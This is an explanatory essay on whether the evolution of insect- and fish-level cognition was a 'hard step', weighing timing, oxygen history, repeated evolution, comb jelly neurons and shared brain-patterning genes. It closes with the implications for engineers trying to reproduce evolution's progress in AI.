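How strongly a 9% chance counts against a hard step between neurons and insects depends on what we would have expected if the step were easy.

Suppose biologists had reason to think that the step, if easy, would take 50 million years on average. It would then have an 86% chance of happening within 100 million years. The short gap would favour an easy step over a hard one by a factor of nearly 10, so someone who began with even odds would end up about 91% confident that the step was easy.

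But biologists have no such estimate. An easy step might take anywhere from a thousand to a billion years. That range covers six factors of ten, so if we treat each as equally likely, the chance of seeing a gap between 30 and 300 million years is about one in six, or 17%. If the step was hard, the chance is about 22%. On this assumption, a gap of around 100 million years slightly favours a hard step.

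Shorter gaps are stronger evidence that a step was easy. A gap of around 20 million years would favour "easy" by a factor of three or four, and a gap of around 6 million by about ten. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues get similar results from a fuller calculation, in which a transition would have to take no more than tens of millions of years to exclude extremely slow rates. Even the discovery of complex cells from 3 billion years ago wouldn't rule out an expected time of more than a trillion years. A second independent origin would be much more decisive, and they give the example of multicellular life, which probably evolved more than 40 times.

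For insect-level cognition, timing adds little to the evidence from repeated evolution. How much it adds depends on whether the true gap is closer to 20 million or 200 million years, and fossils don't yet show which.

### Choosing the gaps after seeing them

The formula gives the chance that a particular gap is short, assuming we picked the gap without knowing its length. But people often notice a fast transition first and then ask whether it could have been hard. With five hard steps, there is a 38% chance that at least one of the five waits is shorter than 100 million years, so a short gap somewhere in Earth's history is unremarkable. People are interested in the evolution of insect and fish brains for reasons unrelated to its speed, which reduces this problem, but no one chose the start and end of that stretch before seeing the dates.

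The same problem affects the evidence for the model. Mills and colleagues list the five hard steps that researchers propose most often: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. These are 0.84 billion years apart on average, and no gap is shorter than half a billion years. Mills and colleagues criticize the model but concede that such regular spacing makes it more plausible.

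Real hard steps would usually be spaced less evenly than the proposed ones. All four gaps between five hard steps would be at least half a billion years long on only about 10% of successful planets. Researchers have also used even spacing to decide which transitions to include, so some of the regularity probably comes from that selection. An evenly spaced list is therefore poor evidence that its transitions were hard, or that the ones it omits, including the origin of the first brains, were easy.

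### Steps that don't wait at a constant rate

Evolution may also work in ways that the darts don't represent. The simplest is a fixed delay, such as the time microbes need to fill the air with oxygen. If delays took up 2 billion of the 5.5 billion years, only 3.5 billion would be left for hard steps, and the best-fitting number of hard steps would drop to three. The chance that a given one of those three would take less than 100 million years is about 8%, hardly different from before. The inference about a single gap can therefore hold even with quite large delays, provided they fell outside that gap.

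Some steps might depend on several things at once. Hanson and colleagues imagine a species that needs the right eye, hand, leg and stomach together, while the variety of each kind of organ slowly grows. The chance of completing such a step rises as a power of time, so the step counts as several hard steps in the formula. A short gap is better evidence against such a combination than against a single rare mutation. Shulman and Bostrom add that the limits on the number of hard steps become tighter if some steps can happen in any order.

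The difficulty of a step may also vary between planets. Sandora (2019), who strongly disfavours the hard-steps model, objects in *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* that most observers should then live where few of the steps were hard. Suppose a step is easy on half of all planets, while on the other half only one planet in a thousand completes it. Then 99.9% of the planets that complete the step will be in the easy half. This is a good objection if difficulty depends on local conditions, but it doesn't apply if a step is equally hard everywhere, as it might be if the obstacle lies in chemistry or in the nature of nervous systems.

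The model also makes it surprising that we orbit the Sun rather than a red dwarf, a small, dim star that typically lasts about a trillion years. The chance of success rises as the *n*th power of the time available, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that planets of red dwarfs should produce intelligence 4 to 10 orders of magnitude more often than planets like ours, if they are otherwise equally suitable. They infer that something makes red dwarfs at least 10,000 times less suitable for complex life, which astronomers may be able to check. Hanson and colleagues propose instead that expanding alien civilisations will soon fill the universe, so observers like us can only appear early. The gap formula doesn't depend on either explanation, but it does depend on the model, which is less credible because it needs one.

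### One-time chances and early dead ends

The most serious limit on the study of early milestones is that some unlikely steps take no time. Hanson and colleagues describe "try-once" steps, which succeed or fail immediately and allow no second attempt. Such a step could eliminate all but one planet in a billion, and the dates of milestones on the surviving planets would show no sign of it.

Shulman and Bostrom apply this idea to nervous systems. Suppose that only some early designs for a nervous system can eventually lead to human-level intelligence, and that whichever design appears first spreads and leaves no room for a competitor. If nervous systems appear quickly on most planets but nearly always with a poor design, nearly all planets reach a dead end. On the rare planet that gets a good design, nervous systems still appear quickly and everything afterwards proceeds at a normal pace. Observers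 there would see a smooth history and might conclude that brains are easy to evolve.

If nervous systems of any kind are very unlikely to evolve, then their origin is an ordinary hard step and the model handles it correctly. The model fails only when a bad design evolves quickly and prevents the good one from evolving.

### Steps that race against extinction

In Carter's model, every completed step is permanent. But an asteroid could wipe out the only organisms that had made a breakthrough, and evolution would have to repeat that step. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a planet then needs luck both to complete the steps and to avoid disasters between them. Long delays after a vulnerable step become less likely on successful planets, and Carter's method would underestimate the number of hard steps.

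In *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022) worked out how large this effect could be. In one version of their model, intelligence requires six steps, each of which would take a thousand times the length of the window on average. Any catastrophe destroys life that hasn't completed the first two steps. When there are about a hundred catastrophes per window, the first two steps on successful planets happen almost back to back, because life that took longer between them was usually destroyed. The other steps are spread evenly over the remaining time. An observer who relied on Carter's model would count only four hard steps instead of six.

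The risk of an evolutionary dead end has the same effect. Suppose that animals with simple nervous systems get stuck in a poor design after 55 million years on average, 1% of the window. A lineage must then reach insect-level cognition before it gets stuck. On planets where one succeeds, the average wait is also about 55 million years, however hard the step is. About 85% of successes take less than 100 million years, compared with 9% without this risk. The short gap would then no longer be evidence against a hard step.

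Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall suggest that this could have happened repeatedly over the last 500 million years. If more complex animals are more vulnerable to catastrophes, each hard step has to come faster than the one before, and history appears to speed up. Several of the changes since the Cambrian could then have been hard steps, whereas earlier models allowed only one or two. The same reasoning weakens the case against hard steps since our split from chimpanzees. A small population of unusual apes might well have died out within a million years or so, and any further hard step would have had to happen before then.

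These possibilities require a fairly specific kind of danger, one that strikes often enough to matter and ends or blocks a lineage that hasn't yet taken the next step, but mostly spares one that has. Such a threat to the first living cells is easy to imagine, because they may have survived in only a few places. A threat that regularly eliminated simple worms but not slightly cleverer ones is harder to imagine. A poor brain design that became entrenched seems more likely to have blocked a lineage at that stage.

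Repeated evolution is the most useful evidence here, because a race makes successful lineages fast without making success more common. It can't explain why the ancestors of bees and octopuses also succeeded, in addition to ours.

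## Whether changes in the Earth's environment explain the timing

Carter could think of no particular reason why observers would have arrived so late if they were easy to evolve. Mills and colleagues, a team of geoscientists and astronomers, reply that geologists know of several. For about nine-tenths of Earth's history, for example, the air held too little oxygen for people to survive. The team proposes that there were no hard steps, and that humans could not evolve until the planet was suitable.

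If changes in the Earth's environment explain the timing, we have to rethink the waiting times in the hard-steps model. A long wait doesn't suggest that an ability was hard to evolve unless it could have appeared sooner. Patel similarly suggested that animal intelligence appeared as soon as there was enough oxygen.

### How the windows opened

In this account, evolution produces each innovation fairly soon after conditions on the planet first allow it. Living things also change those conditions, so one innovation can help make the next possible. Photosynthesis put oxygen into the air, oxygen allowed complex cells and animals to evolve, and land plants later helped raise oxygen to roughly its present level.

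Wang and Li (2026), in *Stagewise oxygenation of the Earth's atmosphere and oceans*, date the three main rises in atmospheric oxygen to 2.4–2.1 billion, 1.3–1.0 billion and 440–410 million years ago. There was almost no oxygen before the first rise, and probably only 0.1% to 1% of today's level for much of the time between the first and the second. Mills and colleagues compare the history of oxygen with what different innovations need:

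| Innovation | Oxygen needed, as a share of today's level | When the air had enough |
|---|---|---|
| Complex cells | 0.001–0.4% | By about 2.2 billion years ago |
| Animals | 0.1–1% | Disputed: long before animals appeared, or only shortly before |
| Humans | 53–59% | 420–400 million years ago |
| Open fires | 88% | About the same time as for humans |

The human figure is based on the highest places where people live permanently.

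An open window explains why an innovation didn't come earlier, but not how evolution produced it. Oxygen also can't explain when life or photosynthesis began, since both came before there was oxygen in the air. Photosynthesis that releases oxygen may not have been possible until the seas cooled, because the bacteria that first evolved it can't grow above about 73°C. Some chemical evidence suggests that the early seas were hotter than 70°C, but many climate models put them between 0 and 40°C. This window is therefore much more speculative than the later ones.

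### Events that seem to have happened only once

Another reason to believe in hard steps is that the most popular candidates all seem to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues describe three ways to interpret such an event:

1. It was improbable.
2. It was probable, but the first success prevented any others.
3. It happened several times, but only one of the lineages survived.

An early success can prevent others by filling the available niche or by destroying the conditions that made it possible. The origin of life may have led to the destruction of its own conditions. Life probably needed an atmosphere without oxygen to start, and later organisms filled the air with oxygen. Life then couldn't have started again in the same way, however easily it started the first time.

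The amoeba *Paulinella chromatophora* shows how evidence that an evolutionary milestone happened more than once could disappear. Plants and algae carry out photosynthesis in plastids, structures descended from free-living bacteria. Biologists long thought that plastids had originated only once, more than a billion years ago. But *Paulinella*'s ancestors took in a different bacterium only 90 to 140 million years ago, and its descendants inside the amoeba now depend on proteins from the amoeba's genes. Biologists know of only three species with plastids from this second origin, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If those three had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have known about the second origin.

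*Paulinella* also shows that an early success doesn't always prevent later ones, since algae had been using plastids for hundreds of millions of years by then.

In 2006 the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij found broader support for the idea of lost lineages. Innovations that seem unique are much more likely than repeated ones to be over 540 million years old, as we would expect if evidence of repeats disappears over time. Vermeij also looked at groups that had independently evolved the same innovation fairly recently. Among those with a fossil record, 50–75% had five or fewer known species, so they could easily have vanished without trace.

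These alternatives weaken the evidence that the events were improbable, but they don't show that the events were probable. We would expect to see a single surviving lineage from an event necessary for our existence if the event was hard, but also if it was easy and later successes were blocked or lost.

### Why insects and fish are different

We don't need any of these explanations for insect-level and fish-level cognition, because several lineages with such abilities are still alive. The first lineage to develop a capable brain evidently didn't stop others from developing one, even though the ancestors of insects, octopuses and fish all lived in the sea. Mills and colleagues compiled eight published lists of hard steps, and only one includes animal intelligence.

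We may have undercounted the lineages that evolved insect-level cognition, since fossils rarely preserve brains and an extinct group could have reached that level without leaving evidence. But we have probably undercounted the lineages that didn't reach it too, since small, soft-bodied worms are even less likely to leave recognisable fossils. Lost lineages therefore don't clearly make this level of cognition look easier to evolve.

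### Whether oxygen held animals back

The first active animals with good eyes and brains appeared around the start of the Cambrian, 539 million years ago. *The social origins of consciousness* describes muscles, fast movement, image-forming eyes and predation as emerging at about this time. None of the three main rises in oxygen happened at that time. The second ended more than 450 million years earlier, and the third began about 100 million years later.

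A smaller rise in oxygen might have been enough. Stanford University's *Revisiting the Cambrian explosion's spark* (2024) reports that a large international study found only minor increases around that time. Erik Sperling, who leads the group, said they were still big enough to "drive big changes in ecology". Sperling had earlier compiled 4,700 measurements of iron in ancient rocks, which showed no statistically significant increase in oxygen-rich water at the start of the Cambrian, according to Scientific American's *What Sparked the Cambrian Explosion?*.

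The best evidence about how much oxygen active animals needed comes from rocks that contain their fossils. Alexander, Zhuravlev and colleagues (2025), in *Low oxygen but dynamic marine redox conditions permitted the Cambrian Radiation*, measured iodine, iron and several trace metals in rocks 527 to 519 million years old at three sites in Siberia. The results indicate that the shallow seas were low in oxygen even where they were full of animals, including trilobites, which were mobile early relatives of insects. Studies of living animals suggest that even energetic animals can live at about 8% of the oxygen level in today's surface waters.

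Alexander and colleagues found brief, modest rises in oxygen, which coincided with trilobites and reef-building sponges spreading into new areas and forming more species. But they conclude that the Cambrian diversification didn't require high oxygen. Oxygen may therefore have limited where animals could live and how many species there were, without preventing active animals from evolving.

Something other than oxygen may also have delayed the first animals. Wang and Li think that oxygen passed 1% of today's level between 1.4 and 1.0 billion years ago, which should have been enough for simple animals. Yet the University of Oxford's *New Oxford study sheds light on the origin of animals* (2023) describes three later deposits that seem well suited to preserving soft bodies but contain no animals. *Oxygen regulation in the earliest animals* dates sponges to 750–800 million years ago. Even by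 that estimate, animals appeared at least 200 million years after there was enough oxygen for them.

Researchers disagree about what the other obstacle was. Nautilus' *Complex Animals Led to More Oxygen, Says Maverick Theory* presents Butterfield's view that the slow part was evolving the network of genes that builds an animal. In the same article, the geologist Timothy Lyons says that several independent lines of evidence point to oxygen. *Experimental snowball earth viscosity drives the evolution of motile multicellularity* argues that the major rise in oxygen came nearly 200 million years too late to explain the origin of animals, and emphasises the thick, cold seawater of worldwide ice ages.

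### Counting from the opening of the window

The hard-steps model's formula for gaps still works if a window opened late, as long as we measure from when it opened. Evolution couldn't produce insect-level or fish-level cognition until animals had both neurons and enough oxygen to use them in an active life, so the relevant interval begins with whichever came later.

Suppose that neurons appeared 650 million years ago and that there was already enough oxygen. The first known fish appeared 132 million years later. With five hard steps in a habitable window of 5.5 billion years, about 11% of hard steps would be that quick.

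If there wasn't enough oxygen for active animals until 540 million years ago, the interval shrinks to 22 million years, and only 2% of hard steps would be that quick. If we count only the 1.64 billion years from then until Earth becomes uninhabitable, and assume two hard steps in that time, the figure is still about 3%.

A gap of about 20 million years is evidence for an easy step, while one of about 100 million years is almost neutral. The timing is therefore noticeably better evidence that this level of cognition is easy to evolve if the window opened late. If it opened before neurons appeared, the original calculation still holds.

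We should be careful about assuming a late window, though. Geologists look for changes around 540 million years ago because they know that animals diversified then. Alexander and colleagues found several small rises in oxygen within eight million years, so anyone looking for a rise just before a particular milestone has a good chance of finding one. The evidence would be stronger if we established how much oxygen active animals needed, and then found that the seas first reached that level shortly before such animals appeared.

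Fossils also suggest that these animals had been developing for some time. The University of Oxford's *'Big Bang' of animal life earlier than thought* (2026) reports fossils of diverse bilaterians from southwest China that are 554 to 539 million years old. They make the start of the Cambrian look less like a sudden beginning, though they don't rule out a later window for active animals with good brains.

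### Replies from defenders of hard steps

Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, accepts that the planet caused long delays but keeps some of the hard steps. In this revised model, the next step can't happen until the planet has finished responding to the previous one. If there are *n* hard steps, a habitable window of length *T* and total delays of *D*, the last step should happen on average at:

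(*n* × *T* + *D*) ÷ (*n* + 1)

Watson estimates a delay of about half a billion years between the first photosynthesis that released oxygen and the lasting rise of oxygen in the air, and at least another billion between the first complex cells and the changes that led to large animals. With a window of 5.7 billion years and delays totaling 1.5 billion, two hard steps predict observers after 4.3 billion years, and three predict them after 4.65 billion. Humans appeared after about 4.56 billion, so two or three steps fit best, compared with four if there were no delays.

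Watson suggests that the hard steps were photosynthesis, probably complex cells, and the combination of traits that sets humans apart. Complex multicellular life doesn't qualify because it evolved several times. This list has no hard step between worms and insects, but that only weakly supports the milestone argument, because Watson was looking for events that happened once and were widely spaced.

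Human evolution is a further problem for Mills and colleagues' explanation. Watson sees no fundamental reason why a technological species couldn't have evolved at any time in the last 500 million years. By Mills and colleagues' own figures, oxygen levels have been high enough for humans for about 400 million years, so oxygen can't explain why we took so long after that. A long series of individually easy steps might explain it, but then much of the delay would be due to biology.

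In *Life Without Hard Steps?* (Overcoming Bias, 2025), Robin Hanson grants that any one of the major steps could have waited for the right conditions. But he objects that Mills and colleagues don't explain why the steps are so evenly spaced, or why the typical gap is about as long as the time Earth has left. The even spacing is weak evidence, since researchers chose the steps partly for their even spacing.

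The time Earth has left is harder to explain. If geology determined when we arrived, we still need to explain why oxygen took a few billion years to build up, which is roughly as long as the Sun keeps a planet habitable. Mills and colleagues suggest that Earth may have been slow and that oxygen may build up faster on other planets. But if many planets are faster, we should expect most observers to live on those, which would make us unusual.

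Hanson also asks why we see no other civilisations if there are no hard steps. The answer could be an obstacle ahead of us, or one that planets either pass or fail immediately, but Hanson thinks Mills and colleagues should at least say what such an obstacle might be.

### Whether the windows opened by luck

Mills and colleagues recognise that the improbable events may have been geological, and they don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. Once photosynthesis had evolved, the first lasting rise in oxygen may have needed only time. Estimates range from about 100,000 years to hundreds of millions of years. In some models, the later rises also follow without any special trigger. But a planet with a different size, composition or orbit might never build up enough oxygen, or might do so too late for anything like humans to evolve.

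Observer selection would hide this kind of luck, because every species that needs plenty of oxygen lives on a planet that has it. We can't correct for this by looking at insects and octopuses, because they depended on the same oxygen as our ancestors. Their success suggests that capable brains evolve fairly easily once the environment allows them, but not that environments usually allow them. Luck with oxygen doesn't affect evolutionary difficulty as defined earlier, which assumes the prerequisites are in place, but it matters a great deal for estimating how many planets have insects.

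Animals may also have created evolutionary opportunities for one another. If the first predators forced other animals to develop better senses and faster reactions, the lineages weren't fully independent, and success in one made success in the others more likely. The earlier calculations would then overstate the evidence from repeated evolution. The overstatement would be large if the main obstacle was that better brains had little use before there were predators, but much smaller if brains required very improbable mutations, since predators couldn't cause those mutations.

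Astronomers may be able to test the two accounts by looking for oxygen on planets around other stars. Mills and colleagues predict that oxygen-rich atmospheres are common on old enough Earth-like planets, while Watson predicts that we almost certainly won't find any produced by life. Because oxygen can also build up without life, Watson recommends looking for methane alongside it. The two gases destroy each other, so finding both would suggest that something keeps replacing them.

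Finding many such planets would be strong evidence that photosynthesis isn't a hard step, but it wouldn't show whether brains had evolved there. Research on Earth is more useful for studying that stage. Mills and colleagues want biologists to work out the full range of conditions each innovation needs, including temperature, acidity and food supply as well as oxygen. They want geologists to find out when Earth first met those conditions.

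## Lucky prerequisites shared by all animals with brains

Insects, octopuses, fish and humans all inherited whatever their worm-like ancestor already had, so their success can't show how much luck it took to produce that worm. This is the most serious objection to the milestone argument, because finding additional clever descendants of the same worm can't answer it.

Suppose the early animals on 10,000 planets are small worms with simple nervous systems. On each of 100 planets, evolution can easily extend the nervous system, so several lineages evolve good brains and one of them produces observers. On the other 9,900, no lineage gets much beyond a worm. All the observers live on the 100 lucky planets, and they find clever animals in several distant lineages. Observers would find the same thing if evolution could easily extend the nervous system on all 10,000 planets. The likelihood ratio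 of this finding between the two cases is therefore 1, and it would still be 1 if Earth had twenty clever lineages.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the abilities of octopuses, crows and elephants as "unbiased evidence". This evidence is unbiased only about what happened after each lineage separated from ours. Shulman and Bostrom warn that observer selection could still hide extraordinary luck in anything the lineages share.

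Lineweaver (2007), in *Paleontological Tests*, argues that two lineages can't converge more than they have diverged. Animals that evolved eyes "independently" have been separate for about 500 million years, or roughly 12% of the history of life. Before that they shared the same ancestors, from which they inherited the same genes and biochemistry. Lineweaver concludes that we can't expect aliens, who never shared this history, to evolve big brains as some of Earth's animals did.

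The 12% figure exaggerates the problem, because the length of a shared history doesn't show how much luck it involved. Lineweaver dates the common ancestor of animals and fungi to about 1.5 billion years ago, so mushrooms share more than half of our history but have no brains. The problem depends on whether something in the history shared by all animals with brains was both necessary for brains and hard to evolve. The main candidates are neurons, the genes that lay out a brain, and an architecture that improves as it grows.

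### The comparison with eyes

Shulman and Bostrom compare brains with eyes. Humans, octopuses and fruit flies have very different eyes, which suggests that evolution produced eyes many times. But all these eyes detect light with proteins called opsins, and shared regulatory genes such as PAX6 help build them. The animals' last common ancestor already had opsins and these regulatory genes.

Counting eyes therefore measures how easily they evolve in animals that already have opsins and PAX6. If opsins had been a one-in-a-trillion accident, we would still see the same variety of eyes today. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that octopus-level cognition might likewise depend on some obscure genetic or physiological mechanism whose origin required extraordinary luck.

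For eyes, we can look for an animal that senses light without the shared parts. In 2012 Rivera, Oakley and colleagues studied a sponge that has no neurons or opsins, but whose larvae steer by light using a ring of pigmented cells. The cells probably detect light with a different protein, cryptochrome. So animals don't seem to have needed opsins to respond to light. But the larvae can't form images, so they don't show that cryptochrome could have led to good eyes.

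### Whether neurons evolved twice

A similar test for neurons requires an animal that evolved them independently. The best candidates are comb jellies, or ctenophores, transparent sea animals that swim by beating rows of tiny hairs. Comb jellies have neurons, while sponges and the tiny, flat placozoans don't. According to *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition*, the neurons of jellyfish and bilaterians almost certainly share an origin, but it is unclear whether comb jelly neurons share it too.

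Biologists have tried to settle the matter by working out which group split off first from all other animals. Studies since 2008 have alternated between sponges and comb jellies, according to Scientific American.

*Ancient gene linkages support ctenophores as sister to other animals* (Schultz, Haddock and colleagues, 2023) compared which genes sit together on chromosomes. According to *The promise and pitfalls of synteny in phylogenomics*, animals share 29 such groups of genes with one single-celled relative and 20 with another. Sometimes two groups end up on the same chromosome and their genes mix, which evolution is very unlikely to undo. Sponges share some of these mixtures with jellyfish and bilaterians. In comb jellies, those groups are still separate, as they are in the single-celled relatives, which suggests that comb jellies split off first.

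By contrast, Redmond and McLysaght (2021), in *Evidence for sponges as sister to all other animals*, reanalysed earlier protein data with models that better describe how proteins change, and the support for comb jellies disappeared. Science has retracted a more recent paper in favour of sponges, by Steenwyk and King, after the two researchers reported errors in their analysis (*Retraction of Research Article*, 2026). One error came from an imbalance between the numbers of sponges and comb jellies in the data.

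Even knowing for certain which group of animals split off first wouldn't tell us how many times neurons evolved. If comb jellies split off first, they may have evolved neurons separately. But *Molecular and electrophysiological properties underlying calcium signaling in muscle cells of ctenophores* describes another possibility, in which the first animals had neurons, which sponges and placozoans later lost or changed beyond recognition. The neuroscientist Leonid Moroz favours separate origins whichever group split off first. *Alternative neural systems* sets out this view, in which the last common ancestor of all living animals had no nerves.

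The case for separate origins is based on how unusual comb jelly neurons are. *Syncytial nets vs. chemical signaling* lists synapses with a distinctive three-part structure, signalling molecules found in no other animals, and a shortage of the small transmitter molecules that other animals use. According to *Neural connectome of the ctenophore statocyst*, early genetic studies found none of the usual markers of neurons in comb jellies.

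In *Syncytial nerve net in a ctenophore*, Burkhardt, Colgren and colleagues (2023) used an electron microscope to reconstruct five neurons from the nerve net of a young comb jelly. The five neurons shared one continuous outer membrane and had no synapses between them, whereas in most animals neurons are separate cells that pass signals to one another across synapses. The net did have ordinary synapses with the cells that drive swimming.

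Burkhardt and colleagues conclude that the net may resemble those of other animals only superficially, but they leave open how many times neurons evolved. A fused net isn't strong evidence for a separate origin. Some jellyfish relatives and bilaterians also have fused neurons, and according to *Syncytial nets vs. chemical signaling*, the fusion is more likely to be a later specialisation. Comb jellies could also have inherited neurons that then changed a great deal over more than 500 million years.

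Suppose comb jellies had a 50% chance of evolving their own neurons if neurons are easy to evolve, and a 0.1% chance if they are hard. A proven second origin would then favour "easy" by a factor of 500. All we actually know is that comb jellies have unusual neurons. Suppose it is equally likely that neurons first appeared before or after comb jellies split off, and that such unusual neurons are ten times as likely if comb jellies evolved their own. The factor is then:

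(0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 10) ÷ (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.001 × 10) ≈ 6

The factor is much smaller because anyone who thinks neurons are very hard to evolve can suppose that comb jellies inherited them. Better evidence that comb jellies evolved neurons separately would raise the factor.

If comb jellies evolved neurons separately, it is also slightly more plausible that our ancestors were lucky to have neurons that evolution could extend more easily. Comb jellies have had hundreds of millions of years to build on theirs, and biologists know of none with anything like insect-level cognition. But corals and jellyfish haven't evolved large brains either, even though their neurons share an origin with ours. Drifting predators such as comb jellies and jellyfish may have little use for a large brain.

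Comb jellies do have one fairly complex centre, the aboral organ, which senses gravity. *The 3D architecture of the ctenophore aboral organ* (Ferraioli, Digel and colleagues, 2026) examines its structure and its connections to the rest of the nervous system. The University of Bergen's *This marine animal is making researchers rethink the origin of the brain* likens the organ to an elementary brain and reports that its pattern of gene activity is unique. Burkhardt, who worked on the study, told the university that evolution "seems to have invented centralised nervous systems more than once".

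This would be a second origin of centralisation, but not of anything like a bee's brain. *Revisiting nerve nets* (Jokura and Jékely, 2026) describes a map of the organ in five-day-old comb jellies. Its nerve net consists of three fused neurons, which seem to coordinate the structures that sense gravity. The neurons have no direct connections to the muscles or the swimming combs.

### The genes that lay out a brain

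Neurons are limited evidence about brains, since jellyfish have neurons too. A lucky ancestor might instead have had an unusually good plan for arranging them. In 2013 the neuroscientists Nicholas Strausfeld and Frank Hirth argued that insects and vertebrates inherited part of such a plan. They compared the insect central complex with the vertebrate basal ganglia, two brain centres that help an animal choose and control its actions. *Evolutionarily conserved mechanisms for the selection and maintenance of behavioural activity* describes the central complex as five connected regions along the midline of the insect brain, and the basal ganglia as a set of nuclei in the forebrain.

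Strausfeld and Hirth later extended the argument to another part of the brain in *Ancestral regulatory mechanisms specify conserved midbrain circuitry in arthropods and vertebrates* (Bridi, Ludlow and colleagues, 2020). The paper compares a boundary in the developing fly brain with the boundary between the midbrain and hindbrain in vertebrates. Corresponding genes are active at both. When the researchers blocked signals from neurons in a centre that grows from the fly boundary, most of the fly groups they tested had trouble righting themselves and climbing. In vertebrates, circuits from the corresponding region also control balance and movement.

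They also found similar stretches of the DNA that controls these genes in flies, mice and humans. One of the human stretches switches on a test gene at the correct boundary in mouse embryos. Earlier experiments had shown that a human gene, *OTX2*, can restore brain formation in fly embryos that lack their own version, and that the fly gene can perform much of the same function in mice.

These results are good evidence that the worm used the genes to mark out regions of its body, but weaker evidence that it had a brain. Acorn worms, marine relatives of vertebrates, also have distinct regions of gene activity from front to back, but no separate central nervous system. Their ancestors may have lost one, though Jokura and Jékely report that biologists disagree about this. Bridi and colleagues also found that a signal organising growth at the vertebrate boundary doesn't do so in flies, and they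 think the cerebellum is a vertebrate innovation.

Critics think animals may have evolved brains independently, using the same inherited genes. Martín-Durán and colleagues found that the genetic layout of the nerve cord, which looks very similar in vertebrates and some marine worms, isn't universal among bilaterians. Nerve nets may therefore have condensed into central nervous systems several times. Jokura and Jékely write that this probably happened more than once within the xenacoelomorphs, a group of simple worms, and that the nervous systems of some members became more diffuse again.

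A good reply to the critics is that centralised nervous systems in different animals have similar genetic layouts, whereas diffuse ones differ from one another. We would expect this if the ancestor had a central nervous system and some of its descendants lost it in different ways. Jokura and Jékely think centralisation may be older than biologists often suppose. According to *Non-visual photoreceptive brain specification in sea urchin larvae*, researchers still debate whether insect, octopus and vertebrate brains share an ancestral structure.

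If the worm that was the common ancestor of humans, insects and octopuses had no brain, then insects and octopuses each evolved one independently, giving us two examples outside our own lineage. If the worm already had a small brain, neither example is evidence about how hard it is to evolve a first brain. Their later improvements would still be evidence, but only about animals that start with a similar brain.

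### An architecture that improves as it grows

Shulman notes in the lecture slides that an early hard step, such as the evolution of a neural architecture that scales well, could go unnoticed. A worm with a few hundred neurons might behave no better with such an architecture than with one that stops working at a million neurons.

Natural selection can't favour a feature because it will be useful 500 million years later. If the worm's nervous system was unusually extensible, this was an accident or a by-product of something that already helped the worm. Whether getting an extensible nervous system took much luck depends on how many of the designs that work in small animals also work in large ones. If most do, nearly any worm would have been good enough, but if hardly any do, planets with observers are the ones where the early animals happened to have the right design.

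Insects, octopuses and vertebrates provide some indirect evidence, because their nervous systems grew larger in such different ways. If good scaling had required a precise overall arrangement of neurons, so much rearrangement would probably have ruined it in at least one of these lineages. Good scaling seems more likely to depend on something basic that all three kept, such as the way connections between neurons change with experience. But the worm they all descend from could have had that feature by luck too.

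The similar learning centres described earlier are just as ambiguous. Bridi and colleagues compare the mushroom bodies of insects with the vertebrate hippocampus because both support memory for places and learning by association. If both structures evolved from a simple learning centre in the worm, that centre is a good candidate for the lucky feature.

The table shows how each answer would change the number of known successes outside our own line.

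| Ability | Extra successes if other lineages evolved it separately | If they inherited it |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1 (comb jellies) | 0 |
| A central brain | At least 2 (insects and octopuses) | 0 |
| A way of learning that scales well | 2 (insects and octopuses) | 0 |
| The full set of insect-level abilities | 2 (insects and octopuses) | Very unlikely, because the worm was too simple |

A zero in the last column leaves the difficulty of that ability unknown. It doesn't show that the ability was hard to evolve.

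### Luck that engineers can bypass

Every kind of luck matters for estimating how common intelligent aliens are, but an engineer designing AI can ignore much of it. Shulman and Bostrom think that favourable geology or a lack of meteor impacts is unlikely to correspond to a serious problem in AI design. Engineers also don't need to reinvent the molecules that supply cells with energy, because computers run on electricity.

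The same applies to the origin of complex cells. *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (2021) reports the biochemist Nick Lane's view that the merger behind complex cells was extremely unlikely, whereas cells seem to have formed larger groups quite readily. If Lane is right, most living planets may have only microbes. That would make intelligent aliens much less likely, but engineers who wanted to rerun evolution on a computer could start from a later stage.

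Neurons are a more difficult case because they do several jobs. They carry signals quickly across the body, which wires do faster. They also change with experience, and computers don't come with a good method for doing that. Computer models might also leave out something important about neurons, although Shulman and Bostrom note that models of single neurons have predicted the behaviour of real ones impressively well. So if evolution needed luck to find a method of learning or an architecture that scales, engineers can't bypass that luck just by using computers.

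Researchers may still be able to copy the result. If the ancestral worm had a lucky design, its descendants still carry some version of it, and Shulman points out that animal nervous systems are easier to study and dissect than human ones. Researchers can look for the design in a fly instead of finding it by chance, as evolution had to. But it is hard to know which details matter, especially if the important one is as obscure as Shulman and Bostrom suggest. Anyone who reruns evolution without copying the design would need the same luck again, and could also run into early dead ends that the hard-steps model does not reveal.

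### Whether the important innovations came later

Shulman and Bostrom's main reply to the objection is that if most of the innovations that matter for AI came after the first nervous systems, then repeated evolution since then is still strong evidence, no matter how much luck the earlier steps required. They cite the AI researcher Shane Legg, who relied on a similar view to argue that people could repeat evolution's progress much faster.

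They also cite Eric Baum, who disagreed. He argued in 2004 that some of the important developments came earlier, because the organisation of the genome helps evolution search for better designs. PAX6 illustrates how this could work. The gene helps to control the building of a whole eye, so a small change in where or when it is active can have a large but orderly effect. Lineweaver similarly describes animals as having inherited a limited set of genetic "toggle switches". Dependence on this kind of genome is a serious problem for someone who wants to evolve AI from random mutations, but less of one for someone who designs or trains a system in another way.

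Even if Baum is wrong, the reply is incomplete, because the evidence from bees and octopuses only covers evolution from the worm-like ancestor they share with us onward. The first neurons are older than that ancestor, since jellyfish have neurons too. Anything that evolved between the first neurons and the worm-like ancestor belongs to the shared history, and this may include learning by association, a very important innovation.

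Two experiments from 2023 suggest that animals can learn from experience without a brain like ours. Bielecki, Garm and colleagues put box jellyfish in a tank with grey bars on the wall. The jellyfish bumped into the wall at first, but learned within minutes to steer away from it. Botton-Amiot, Martinez and Sprecher trained sea anemones to pull back from a light by pairing it with an electric shock. The lineage of both animals separated from ours before the worm-like common ancestor of animals with brains existed.

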